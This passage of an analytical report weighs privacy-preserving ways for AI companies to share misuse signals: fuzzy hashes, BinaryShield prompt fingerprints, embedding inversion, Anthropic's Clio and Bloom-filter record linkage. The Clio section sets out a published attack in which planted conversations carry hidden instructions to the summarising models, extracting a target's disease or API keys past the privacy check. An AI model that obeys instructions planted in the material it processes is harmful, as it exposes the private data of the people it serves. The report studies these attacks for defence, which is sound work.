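A fuzzy hash can reveal whether a file contains a known fragment, even when the fragment is too small for the ordinary comparison to find. Uhlig, Struppek and Baier (2023) trained a neural network to detect such fragments from a file's ssdeep or TLSH hash. In *Combining AI and AM* (2022), an earlier version of the study, the network was right more than 90% of the time for several file types, including PDFs and spreadsheets. The technique is useful for investigators, but a member of a sharing scheme could also use it to check whether a rival's file contained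 a particular passage.

#### Google's FLoC

FLoC was a Google proposal for showing people relevant adverts without telling advertisers which websites they had visited. Chrome computed a SimHash from the websites a person had visited in the past week. Google then grouped people whose hashes began with the same bits, and advertisers saw only the group's identifier. A 2021 trial had about 33,000 groups, each with at least 2,000 people.

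Turati and colleagues tested whether an attacker could work backwards from the hash. They had no public collection of browsing histories, so they used lists of films people had watched, as Google's researchers had done. For a 15-bit hash, their software found a plausible list of films with the same hash in 64% of attempts, taking about five seconds each. The success rate fell to 34% at 20 bits, the maximum in the FLoC trial. They also described how an attacker could use fake users to isolate the real people in a group.

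Many different film lists can have the same hash, so a list that matches the target's hash may not be the target's list. The researchers trained a neural network on 120,000 real lists to make realistic guesses, and kept the parts that fitted the target's hash. On average, the target had watched about 12% of the films in the resulting lists. In about 28% of cases, the list contained more than a tenth of the target's films. The researchers concluded that the attack broke FLoC's promise of privacy.

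Much of this success came from knowing what people usually watch. About 9% of the network's guesses were correct before the software used the hash, and the hash raised that by only about three percentage points. The test also covered only five people's lists. It is good evidence that a SimHash leaks some information, but not that someone could reconstruct much of a person's history from one short hash.

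Repeated hashes are a bigger problem. Turati and colleagues cite a study by Berke and Calacci (2022), which found that tracking people's FLoC groups over time could identify 95% of devices after four weeks. A company that shared a new hash of a customer's activity every week could create the same risk, even if each hash revealed little on its own.

#### Taxi journeys in Porto

The researchers also attacked MinHash Hierarchy, a 2017 proposal for measuring traffic. Its roadside checkpoints record passing vehicles but store only a MinHash signature of the whole group. The system's designers claimed that it provided differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result.

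Turati and colleagues disproved the claim with a counterexample. A MinHash signature stores the smallest hash value in a group, so removing the vehicle with that value always changes the signature. Someone who knows a vehicle's identifier can also rule out any checkpoint where the stored value is larger than the vehicle's own hash value, because the stored value would be lower if the vehicle had passed.

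A test of the attack used 30,000 taxi journeys in Porto, Portugal, and 7,744 simulated checkpoints. A journey passed an average of 26 checkpoints, and the attack narrowed the possible checkpoints to about 806, or roughly 10% of the map. For some checkpoints, an attacker could also be almost certain that a particular taxi had passed. The attack requires a list of possible identifiers, like dictionary attacks on hashed phone numbers. Listing every phrase that might appear in a prompt would be harder, but an attacker could easily test for a few phrases of interest.

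#### Possible defences

Turati and colleagues recommend adding random noise to achieve real differential privacy. A checkpoint might sometimes replace a vehicle's real value with a random one, so nobody could be sure a match was genuine. Two existing versions of MinHash, PrivMin and PrivRec, protect individual signatures. But the researchers note that the designers of these versions had not shown that the protection holds when an attacker with a shared database combines signatures from many places. Noise would also make legitimate matching less reliable.

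Shorter hashes also reveal less, but they are worse at telling similar items from different ones. Using them conflicts with the advice on preventing evasion, which favors hashes that grow with the file and reflect every byte. Such hashes contain more information about the file.

GIFCT says that nobody can reverse its hashes, but it was more cautious in 2023, when Thorley, then its director of technology, acknowledged signs that AI systems could reverse some types. Reversal hardly matters for hashes of published manifestos, but it would matter much more for a database of hashed prompts.

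### Rewriting with AI models

Automated tools could disguise programs long before language models existed. *Similarity-based matching meets Malware Diversity* (Payer, Crane and colleagues, 2014) described how software can randomise a program's code and data to produce many versions that do the same thing but contain different bytes. Similarity matching assumes that versions of the same malware resemble each other, and these tools remove much of that resemblance.

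AI models let people without specialist tools do this kind of rewriting, and can restructure a program as well as randomise its details. The suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware is one example. A fuzzy hash can recognise a rebuilt program only if enough of the old code remains. One or two minor kinds of change to the source code defeated ssdeep and sdhash in 2014, so neither is likely to recognise a program that a model has largely rewritten.

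Text is even easier to rewrite. "Transfer the funds before this evening" means much the same as "Please send the money today", but the sentences have no word pairs in common. Their Jaccard similarity is therefore 0, and the banding formula gives a match probability of 0 however many bands the system uses. SimHash can also miss paraphrased prompts when it works from their words. A scammer can ask a model for a thousand versions of a message at little cost and send each version only once.

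These hashes are still useful against people who don't bother to reword their messages. MinHash would easily connect requests that share a fixed prompt, like Alibaba's, or a template, like the Kenyan operator's, even if names, dates or a few other words varied. Software has to compare meaning to connect thoroughly reworded messages.

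## Fingerprints and summaries of AI conversations

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so "Transfer the funds before this evening" and "Please send the money today" should have similar embeddings. A company could therefore use embeddings to find reworded copies of a harmful prompt. Sharing embeddings with another company is risky because researchers have repeatedly recovered the original text from embeddings.

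Microsoft and Anthropic have each published a system that could let companies share something less revealing than the conversations themselves. Microsoft's BinaryShield turns a prompt into a short, noisy code. Anthropic's Clio groups similar conversations and writes a description of each group. Both companies built their systems for internal use, so their tests cover only some of what rival companies would want to know.

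### How BinaryShield makes a fingerprint

Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, start from a problem inside large companies. Microsoft runs several AI services, some for businesses and some for consumers, and privacy rules prevent them from showing each other their users' prompts. If one service detects a prompt injection, which is text that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards, the others may miss the same attack for months. BinaryShield lets the first service warn the others in seven steps:

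1. The service removes personal details from the prompt. For example, it replaces a customer's name with the placeholder [PERSON] and an account number with [ACCOUNT].
2. It computes an embedding of the remaining text.
3. It replaces each positive number in the embedding with 1 and every other number with 0.
4. It flips some of these bits at random.
5. It sends the result, a prompt fingerprint, to the other services.
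6. Each of the other services makes fingerprints of its own stored prompts in the same way and looks for any within a chosen Hamming distance.
7. It reports back only how many matches it found.

Suppose an embedding had only four numbers: 0.8, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.6. The third step would turn them into 1010, and a random flip of the last bit would give 1011. Throwing away the size of each number makes the fingerprint much smaller and should make the prompt harder to recover. A service can also attach details such as the region and the tools the model used, but Gill and colleagues had no public data to test that part.

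### Randomised response and differential privacy

The random flips come from randomised response, a survey method that Warner proposed in 1965. Suppose people answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully 88% of the time and give the opposite answer 12% of the time, with a random device deciding which. Anyone who answered "yes" can plausibly say that their true answer is "no". The researcher knows how often answers are false, so they can still estimate how many people in a large group would truthfully say yes.

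BinaryShield treats every bit as an answer of this kind. It keeps each bit with probability:

e^α / (e^α + 1)

Here e is about 2.718, and α sets the amount of noise. When α is 0, BinaryShield keeps half the bits and flips half, so the fingerprint is pure noise. When α is 2, it has about an 88% chance of keeping each bit, so it flips about 92 bits of a 768-bit fingerprint on average.

Both fingerprints in a comparison are noisy, so two fingerprints of the same prompt differ at about 161 positions. Two random strings differ at about 384. The threshold for a match has to fall between these numbers, and in one test it was 276.

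Randomised response is a simple way to achieve differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about an input from a system's output. In local differential privacy, each participant adds the noise before sending anything, so nobody has to trust a central collector. The formal requirement is that, for any two inputs x and x′ and any output y:

P(y given x) ≤ e^ε × P(y given x′)

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. For a single bit in BinaryShield, the budget is α. At α = 2, a received 1 is e^α ≈ 7.4 times as likely if the true bit was 1 as if it was 0, which still leaves some doubt about the true bit.

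### How well the fingerprints match

Gill and colleagues used GPT-4o to alter real jailbreak prompts, either by replacing up to 20 words with synonyms or by paraphrasing the whole prompt. They mixed the pairs of original and altered prompts with an equal number of pairs of unrelated ordinary prompts. They then compared BinaryShield at α = 2 with SimHash, which works from a text's words.

The test uses the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of reported matches that are correct, with recall, the share of true matches that the system finds:

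F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On paraphrased prompts, BinaryShield had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash (precision 0.75, recall 0.80). The methods were nearly equal when only ten words changed, and BinaryShield led by 0.99 to 0.96 when 20 changed. BinaryShield's advantage is therefore mainly in finding thoroughly reworded prompts, which word-based hashes miss.

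More noise makes the fingerprints less useful. These are the results for paraphrased prompts:

| α | Average number of bits flipped, out of 768 | F1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 336 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 207 | about 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 140 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 92 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 36 | 0.95 |

BinaryShield would score below 0.94 on a real service, where almost all prompts are unrelated to the attack. Its precision of 0.92 and recall of 0.95 imply that it wrongly matched about 8% of the unrelated pairs in the test. At that rate, comparing one fingerprint with 100,000 unrelated prompts would produce about 8,000 false matches. The real number could be lower, because ordinary prompts may resemble an attack prompt less than they resemble each other. But Gill and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on their own test data, which tends to inflate the results.

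A second test was closer to a real search. Gill and colleagues hid attack prompts among up to 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and searched for each one using a related version of it. This time they used a larger embedding model from OpenAI. With 100,000 prompts and α set to 2, BinaryShield ranked the correct prompt first in 79.2% of searches and in the top five in 92.9%. The figures for ordinary embeddings with no privacy protection were 85.3% and 96.5%. BinaryShield was also 38 times as fast, completing 968 searches in 0.38 seconds.

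These figures are encouraging for an investigator who already suspects that a related attack is there. But the search always ranks some result first, even at a service that has never received the attack, so the search test doesn't show how often BinaryShield would raise a false alarm at such a service.

### The privacy claim

α is the budget for one bit, and budgets add up. If the fingerprints of two prompts would differ at 100 positions before the noise, the total budget for telling those prompts apart is 100 × α, or 200 at α = 2. For two prompts that differ in all 768 bits, the total is 1,536. The formal guarantee then allows an output to be e^1536 times as likely under one prompt as under the other. That number has 668 digits, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

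Unrelated prompts would more typically differ in about half their bits, but that still gives a total of 768. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes budgets of 25 and 50 as relatively large and probably inadequate in practice. Limiting the total for 768 bits to 25 would require an α of about 0.03, but accuracy in BinaryShield's search test had already fallen to 0% at α = 0.1.

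Gill and colleagues do not give a total budget for a fingerprint. They say the noise makes recovering a prompt practically impossible, but they did not test any reconstruction attacks, which they treat as a separate concern. They show that the noise flips as many bits as the formula predicts. They also take the remaining distance between the original and noisy fingerprints as a sign of privacy, but that distance only measures the amount of noise and does not show how much an attacker could still learn.

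When the guarantee is weak, privacy depends mostly on removing personal details and on how hard it is to recover text from a string of signs. This does not prove that anyone can read the prompts, but Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the software may not recognise every personal detail.

Someone who receives a fingerprint can also test guesses against it, as they can with a MinHash signature. An honest recipient tests its own prompts the same way, so noise strong enough to prevent guessing would also prevent legitimate matching.

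This matters less in the setting Microsoft designed BinaryShield for. The attacker in its threat model is a user who sends harmful prompts and never sees a fingerprint, and all the services belong to one company. A scheme between rival companies would also have to withstand curious members. The companies would have to agree on one embedding model, because fingerprints from different models are not comparable. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange collections of jailbreaks, so they would need fingerprints mainly for prompts that contain a user's own words.

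### Recovering text from embeddings

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) introduced the best-known attack, vec2text. One model generates a first version of the text behind an embedding, and a second repeatedly corrects it by comparing its embedding with the target. At its best, the attack recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. A token is a word or part of a word, so these passages were about two dozen words long.

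Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the experiment and got 94%. Longer passages were much harder to recover exactly. With passages of about 81 tokens and an OpenAI embedding model, both teams recovered only about 8% exactly, although most of the individual words were right. Seputis and colleagues also tried the attack on leaked passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture, and recovered 36% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones.

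The newest results cover embedding models that companies currently sell. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried to recover texts from their embeddings, using 800 texts of each of five kinds, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows how many of the prompts they recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces.

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General prompts |
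|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

These rates are lower than 92%, but Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction, while Morris and colleagues used up to 50 and a wider search. The health prompts may have been easier to recover because many follow a standard form, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, so these results are not evidence that medical records are especially easy to recover.

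An attacker can learn something private from an embedding without recovering the exact words. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) developed an attack that works on different embedding models without separate training for each. They tried it on the openings of emails from the energy company Enron. From one email, it produced a garbled text that still revealed a colleague's promotion to managing director. GPT-4 judged that more than 80% of the reconstructions leaked information about the original email, though this was an easy standard to meet because any information counted.

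The attacks also need less data to prepare than they used to. According to *ALGEN* (2025), earlier methods needed between 100,000 and 5 million texts paired with their embeddings, while its own method needs only a few. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares the published attacks and finds that all of them require either some leaked examples or access to the embedding model, which every participant in a scheme like BinaryShield has.

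#### Noisy and shortened embeddings

Morris and colleagues found that adding a small amount of random noise to embeddings could defeat their attack while keeping the embeddings useful for search. They warned that an attacker might adapt by training on noisy embeddings, or might still infer general facts, such as a patient's area of treatment, without recovering the exact text.

Later researchers adapted their attacks to noise. The attack of Zhang and colleagues still worked at a low noise level. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes a method that removes noise from the embedding before reconstructing the text. On noisy embeddings, it scored about 154% higher than vec2text on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 100. Noise had badly weakened vec2text, so this relative improvement doesn't mean the reconstructed texts were close to the originals.

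Storing the numbers in an embedding less precisely also makes the original text harder to reconstruct. Seputis and colleagues rounded each number to one of 256 values (8 bits). On one collection of texts, the BLEU score of the reconstructions fell from 59.1 to 19.0, while search results stayed the same. On another, the score fell only from 35.9 to 27.3.

BinaryShield goes much further, reducing each number to one of two values and then flipping some of them. That probably makes reconstruction harder than in any of these experiments. But these studies tested other kinds of noise and rounding, so they don't show how much text an attacker could recover from BinaryShield's fingerprints. Seputis and colleagues also used attack models trained on unrounded embeddings, and the research on noise suggests that an attack designed for the protected embeddings would do better.

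### Descriptions instead of fingerprints

A company could share a description of a pattern across many conversations instead of anything computed from an individual prompt. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) explains how Anthropic produces such descriptions automatically. Claude first summarises each conversation in a sentence or two, with instructions to leave out private information. Clio then groups summaries whose embeddings are close together and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. Claude gives each remaining group a title and a short description, and a model finally checks for private details and removes any that contain them.

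In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic checked the results from 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions.

Clio has found misuse that was invisible in single conversations. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play. Clio also flagged accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Some of these operations varied their wording enough that a search for matching text would have missed them.

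Another AI company with a similar system could check whether any of its own groups matched a description of the spam operation. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio may miss misuse spread subtly across requests to different companies' models, and comparing groups could help catch it. Comparing them would not help with rare misuse, such as one person's attempt to make a weapon, because Clio only finds patterns that recur in many conversations.

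The privacy protections are also weaker when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse. Anthropic turns off the minimum group size, which would otherwise make Clio discard an operation run from two or three accounts. It also turns off the final privacy check and lets a small number of authorised staff trace the results back to accounts. The reassuring privacy tests therefore apply to Clio's research results, not to the misuse results that would be most useful to another company's investigators.

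The descriptions can also make people look guiltier than they are. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the descriptions tend to reflect the worst interpretation of a conversation, so ordinary legal guidance might be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". In Anthropic's original checks, roughly 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's results, and a company that received the descriptions would need to be at least as careful.

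### Extracting private details from summaries

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could make a system like Clio reveal what one person had said. They ran their own copy of Clio and added invented medical conversations to 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn which of 47 diseases they had.

The attacker planted conversations that resembled the target's and contained hidden instructions for the models that write the summaries. If Clio put them in the same group as the target's conversation, the instructions could make the group's description include the target's medical history. The planted conversations also helped the group reach the minimum size, which is meant to hide each person among many others. If the minimum were 50 conversations, for instance, the attacker could supply 49 of them.

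Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio with four families of models and attacked 100 conversations with each. In one version, the attacker used a language model to help and always gave an answer. In a more cautious version, the attacker answered only when a description clearly matched the target.

| Models running Clio | Correct when always answering | How often the cautious attacker answered | Cautious answers that were correct |
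|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

Guesses based on the age, gender and symptom alone were right 22% of the time. The study's headline figure of 65% comes from the Qwen models, but Anthropic had not designed Clio's instructions for those models. The Claude results are a better guide to Anthropic's system, although Annamalai and colleagues had to replace one of the original Claude models, which was no longer available.

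The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version worked on 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Most people would be safe among 100,000 conversations, but the attacker could still be confident about the few who weren't, which is a serious failure for a system meant to protect everyone.

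Annamalai and colleagues gave Clio's final privacy check 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them as a privacy violation. More than half got the best possible privacy score. The reasoning in the checking models' outputs was that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender were common details, but someone who already knew those details could use them to recognise the target.

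Secret API keys are at risk as well as medical history. In another test, the researchers extracted keys from 56 of 100 artificial programming conversations. The users in those conversations had asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably made it more likely to survive the first summary.

Differential privacy offered better protection. Urania, a system similar to Clio, adds noise, so a description may mention a disease that nobody in the group discussed. With a privacy budget of 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, depending on the models. With a budget of 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Urania's descriptions are less useful than Clio's, even with budgets this large.

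#### Anthropic's response

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic and did not attack its live system. By their account, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack would be and said it was exploring better filters and limits on access.

Anthropic (2026) has since given three outside research groups results from Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Each group studied descriptions and statistics of about 250,000 conversations without seeing the conversations. Anthropic also published the results.

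The appendix to that announcement discusses planted conversations, though it does not mention *CLIOPATRA*. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. It publishes the dates of the conversations only after a study, takes a random sample and has staff review every description. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the descriptions and identified no one. Even so, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group.

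Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit does not rule out their attack. The Imperial team worked from finished descriptions, so it could not plant anything. An outside researcher, or someone they know, might learn a study's design in advance, and malicious actors already send Claude huge numbers of automated requests. Human review may not be enough either. One version of the attack, in which the descriptions looked like harmless requests for help with a paper about the disease, worked almost as often on Claude models as the obvious version.

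Random sampling is Anthropic's strongest defence. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the study, and the target's own conversation would still have only a one-in-1,000 chance of being included.

A scheme for sharing misuse signals would lose much of that protection, because companies would look for suspicious conversations instead of sampling randomly from all conversations. It would also attract the people best able to plant conversations, such as the operators of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's first distillation report. Even if they didn't want anyone's private information, they could plant enough similar conversations to create a false pattern of misuse, and sharing a description of it would lead investigators at several companies to pursue the wrong people.

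## Linking account records with Bloom filters

Record linkage means finding records in different databases that belong to the same person. *Information Leakage in Data Linkage* (Christen, Schnell and Vidanage, 2025) gives an invented example. A health database contains John Eliott of London, born on 23 July 1979, and an education database contains Jon Elliott of Brixton, born on 23 January 1979. A person might suspect that they are the same man. Exact matching on hashed values would miss the link, because the first name, surname, town and date of birth all differ, and even slightly different values have unrelated cryptographic hashes.

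Health researchers often have to link records from databases that have no common identity number. They compare names, addresses and birth dates instead, which may be missing, out of date or misspelt. *Privacy-preserving record linkage using Bloom filters* (Schnell, Bachteler and Reiher, 2009) proposed a way to encode names so that similar spellings get similar codes. Most organisations that link encoded records now use some version of this method. AI companies could in principle use it to look for banned customers who have opened accounts elsewhere with slightly different details.

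### How a Bloom filter encodes a name

The method starts by splitting each name into pairs of neighbouring characters, with a blank added at both ends. Writing the blank as an underscore, "smith" gives _s, sm, mi, it, th and h_, while "smyth" gives _s, sm, my, yt, th and h_. Each name has six pairs, and they share four. The Dice coefficient measures this overlap as twice the number of shared pairs divided by the total number in both names:

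2 × 4 / (6 + 6) = 8/12 ≈ 0.67

Identical names score 1, and names with no pairs in common score 0.

A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. The software puts each letter pair in the name through several hash functions. Each function gives a position in the row, and the software sets the bit there to 1. A bit that is already 1 stays 1. The finished filter records which pairs the name contains without listing them.

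Schnell and colleagues illustrate this by comparing "smith" and "smyth" using 30-bit filters and two hash functions. The pair "_s" switches on bits 1 and 5 in both filters, while "yt" switches on bits 2 and 3 only in the filter for "smyth". The filter for "smith" has 11 bits on and the filter for "smyth" has 10, with eight in common. Their Dice coefficient is 2 × 8 / (11 + 10), or about 0.76.

This is higher than 0.67 because some letter pairs landed on the same bits. Such overlaps can also make a filter seem to contain a pair that isn't in the name. The probability of this is approximately:

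(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

Here m is the number of bits in the filter, k is the number of hash functions, and n is the number of letter pairs stored. In the small example, m = 30, k = 2 and n = 6, so the probability is about 11%. With 1,000 bits and ten hash functions, it is less than one in a trillion. Both figures are error rates for a single letter pair. The chance of confusing two people is much higher, because different people can have similar names.

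The organisations also mix a shared secret key into the hash functions. As with keyed hashes of email addresses, this stops outsiders from testing guesses, but the organisations can still do so. Schnell and colleagues therefore have a third party without the key compare the filters. The third party reports which records match, identifying them by random numbers instead of names.

The organisations also have to prepare their data in the same way. In the kidney disease study *Unlocking Potential within Health Systems Using Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage*, the organisations holding the data agreed on a template for extracting it and a password for encoding it.

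### One filter per detail or one per person

An organisation can make a separate filter for each detail, such as first name, surname and town. It can then give more weight to an unusual surname than to a common town, and ignore missing details. But a separate surname filter helps an attacker by making it easy to see which surnames are common.

A cryptographic long-term key puts the letter pairs from several details into one filter. Two people called Smith then usually have different filters, because their first names and addresses differ. A related design, the record-level Bloom filter, makes a filter for each detail and then combines bits sampled from them, taking more from the details most useful for matching. *Privacy preserving linkage using multiple match-keys* notes that combined filters do not handle missing details well and probably link records less accurately than separate ones,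 although nobody had published a thorough comparison.

### Accuracy and use in health research

Schnell and colleagues tested their method on two German administrative databases, each with about 15,000 people. Their method was about as accurate as comparing the unencoded letter pairs, and more accurate than a phonetic code, an older method that gives the same code to names that sound alike. The phonetic code produced many more false matches.

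Larger projects have had similar results. *Automated Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filter Encryptions of Health Records* (Kroll and Steinmetzer, 2014) cites a study of 26 million hospital admission records that found using Bloom filters did not reduce quality. Australia's Centre for Data Linkage is a little more cautious, reporting in *Population Data Centre Profiles* that encoded linkage can equal ordinary linkage "under optimal conditions".

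*Breaking BAD?* (Armknecht and Schäfer, 2026) lists several real uses of Bloom filters for linking records. A Brazilian project linked official records of about 114 million people. An Australian project linked the health records of more than a million patients from over 100 healthcare providers. Researchers have also developed versions for a national study in Switzerland and for medical records in Germany.

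In their own test, Armknecht and Schäfer matched 24,613 artificial customer records against a list of 26,625 correct records. The customer records had 16,100 errors and 1,841 missing details. The software accepted a match only if the Dice coefficient was above 0.85 and each record was the other's closest match. Ordinary Bloom filters achieved an F1 score of about 99%.

These conditions were favourable because the records included names, birth dates, genders, addresses and postcodes, and the customers came from the same artificial population as the correct list. In a search for banned users, nearly all the customers would be absent from the list, which would create many more chances for a false match.

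### Why the filters leak information

Schnell and colleagues warned in their original paper that the third party could attack the filters by studying how often each bit is on. The pair "th" always switches on the same bits, so if "th" is common in the names, those bits are often on together. Someone who knows how often letter pairs occur in ordinary names can compare those frequencies with the patterns in the filters. They don't need the secret key, because the key changes which bits "th" uses but not how often the pair occurs.

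Filters also preserve similarity, which is the reason for using them. If two people have similar names and live on the same street, their filters will be similar too. An attacker with an ordinary list of the same people can look for the same pattern of similarities in both. Better hash functions cannot prevent this, because the third party needs those similarities to link records.

### Attacks that recover names

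*A Graph Matching Attack on Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* (Vidanage, Christen and colleagues, 2020) credits Kuzu and colleagues with publishing the first attack in 2011. They assumed the attacker had a list of ordinary names and knew the number of hash functions. Their software used the frequencies of letter pairs to work out which bits those pairs probably set.

In 2014 Niedermeyer and colleagues, including Schnell himself, attacked the original method by exploiting a shortcut in it. The method calculated all the positions for a letter pair from two hash functions, which left far fewer possible patterns than independent functions would. Kroll and Steinmetzer automated the attack and extended it to filters that held several personal details.

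In 2018, Peter Christen and other researchers introduced a different attack, called pattern mining, which finds groups of bits that are often on together and identifies the letter pairs that produced them. The attacker does not need to know the encoding settings, and the attack works even if no two people have the same filter. This made it more realistic than earlier attacks that depended on many people sharing an identical filter.

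The results below for North Carolina voter records come from *Strengthening Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage using Diffusion* (Armknecht, Heng and Schnell, 2023). The other results come from Vidanage and colleagues.

| Attack | Test data | What the attacker had besides the filters | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niedermeyer and colleagues | 7,580 different German surnames | Information about common surnames | The 934 most frequent surnames |
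| Kroll and Steinmetzer | 100,000 filters | A list of similar people | 44% of the encoded values |
| Pattern mining | 222,251 North Carolina voter records | Frequencies of common letter pairs | At most 27,665 records, or 12% |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Nearly 470,000 US voter records | All the settings and the secret keys | 77% of the encoded values |
| Graph matching | North Carolina voter records | A list of almost exactly the same people | 55.1% of the records |

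The percentages are hard to compare because the researchers counted different things. Niedermeyer and colleagues recovered about 12% of the surnames, but these were the most common ones, so much more than 12% of the population would have them. Vidanage and colleagues report that pattern mining recovered about 35,000 values when they include partial recoveries.

Mitchell's attack is the most worrying for AI companies that share a key, because it shows what a curious member could do if it obtained another member's filters. The design therefore needs a trustworthy third party.

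#### Graph matching

Vidanage and colleagues developed an attack that works on any encoding that preserves similarity. The attack builds two graphs, one from the encoded records and one from an ordinary list of names, with lines joining similar records. It then looks for records that have similar positions in the two graphs.

The attack was tested on 25,343 artificial census records encoded with Bloom filters and two newer methods that were supposed to be safer. Tabulation min-hashing uses a more complex version of MinHash and keeps one bit from each result. Two-step hashing turns each record into a set of numbers. The table shows the share of records that the attack identified correctly, averaged over various settings.

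| Encoding | First name and surname | First name, surname and street address |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bloom filter | 39.8% | 67.3% |
| Tabulation min-hashing | 55.1% | 33.4% |
| Two-step hashing | 58.8% | 22.5% |

With names alone, the two newer methods did worse than the one they were meant to replace. Vidanage and colleagues concluded that encoding more details makes the attack harder, but the attack on Bloom filters did better when street addresses were included. That result depended on estimating how the encoding distorted similarities and adjusting for it. Without the adjustment, the success rate with addresses was 10%.

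The attacker in this test had an unencoded copy of the same list. In the voter test, the two lists were from different months but contained the same people. *On the effectiveness of graph matching attacks against privacy-preserving record linkage* (Heng, Armknecht and colleagues, 2022) found that success falls sharply unless the lists overlap almost completely. So the figures are a good guide to the risk for a national register, where an attacker might have a nearly complete list of the population, but they probably overstate the risk for a small list of banned accounts.

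Schäfer, Armknecht and Heng re-examined graph matching in *R+R* (2024). According to Armknecht and Schäfer, the study found that the attack could identify people in most existing encodings, including Bloom filters and both newer methods. Only a defence called diffusion showed some resistance. A company with large computers could run the attack without much difficulty. The study's code, *Graph Matching Attacks Against Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage*, can handle up to 5,000 records on a powerful laptop, although repeating all the experiments requires at least 400 gigabytes of memory.

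### Defences against frequency attacks

Putting several details into one filter makes common names harder to spot, but both pattern mining and the attack by Kroll and Steinmetzer worked on combined filters. Researchers have therefore proposed several further changes to the filters.

Salting mixes another detail, such as the year of birth, into the hash functions. The pair "th" then switches on different bits for people born in 1979 and people born in 1980, so an attacker has fewer records to search for each pattern. DFG's *Developing realistic attack models for privacy preserving record linkage*, a summary of a German research project, reports that salting can significantly reduce an attack's chance of success. The project also found that the method used by German cancer registries was more vulnerable to "almost trivial attacks" than earlier publications had suggested.

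Salting misses more true matches when the extra detail is less reliable. John Eliott's two records have the same year of birth but different months, so they would still match if the organisations used the year as a salt. If they used the full date, his filters would look unrelated.

Folding cuts a filter in half and compares the halves bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. For example, 10110010 has the halves 1011 and 0010, which give 1001. This makes it harder to use pattern mining to find which bits a letter pair switched on. A related technique, Rule 90, compares each bit's two neighbours in the same way and replaces the bit with the result. Both techniques distort the similarity between records, so they can cause missed and false matches. Armknecht and colleagues found that Rule 90 did not mix the bits enough to be safe.

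Another defence flips some bits at random, as BinaryShield does with prompt fingerprints. Suppose ten hash functions put the 30 letter pairs in a person's details into a 1,000-bit filter, turning on about 259 bits. If two organisations each flip 5% of the bits at random, the Dice coefficient for two identical records falls from 1 to about 0.83, which is below the match threshold of 0.85 that Armknecht and Schäfer used. The organisations could lower the threshold, but would then get more false matches.

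Armknecht and colleagues observe that every earlier defence makes linkage slower or less accurate, and that nobody had properly analysed how much security any of them provides. *Differential Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filters for Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* (2024) reports a later attack that recovered private information with high accuracy from Bloom filters protected by some of these defences.

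### Defences against graph matching

Graph matching relies on how similar each record is to many others, while the third party only needs to recognise records that are almost the same. Diffusion, which Armknecht and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses this difference by making a new code in which each bit depends on several secretly chosen bits of the Bloom filter. The new bit is 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

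If two filters agree at any given position with probability p, and each new bit depends on t old ones, the new codes agree at a position with probability:

½ + ½(2p − 1)^t

When t = 10, this gives:

| Agreement between the Bloom filters | Agreement after diffusion |
|---:|---:|
| 99% | 91% |
| 95% | 67% |
| 90% | 55% |
| 80% | 50% |

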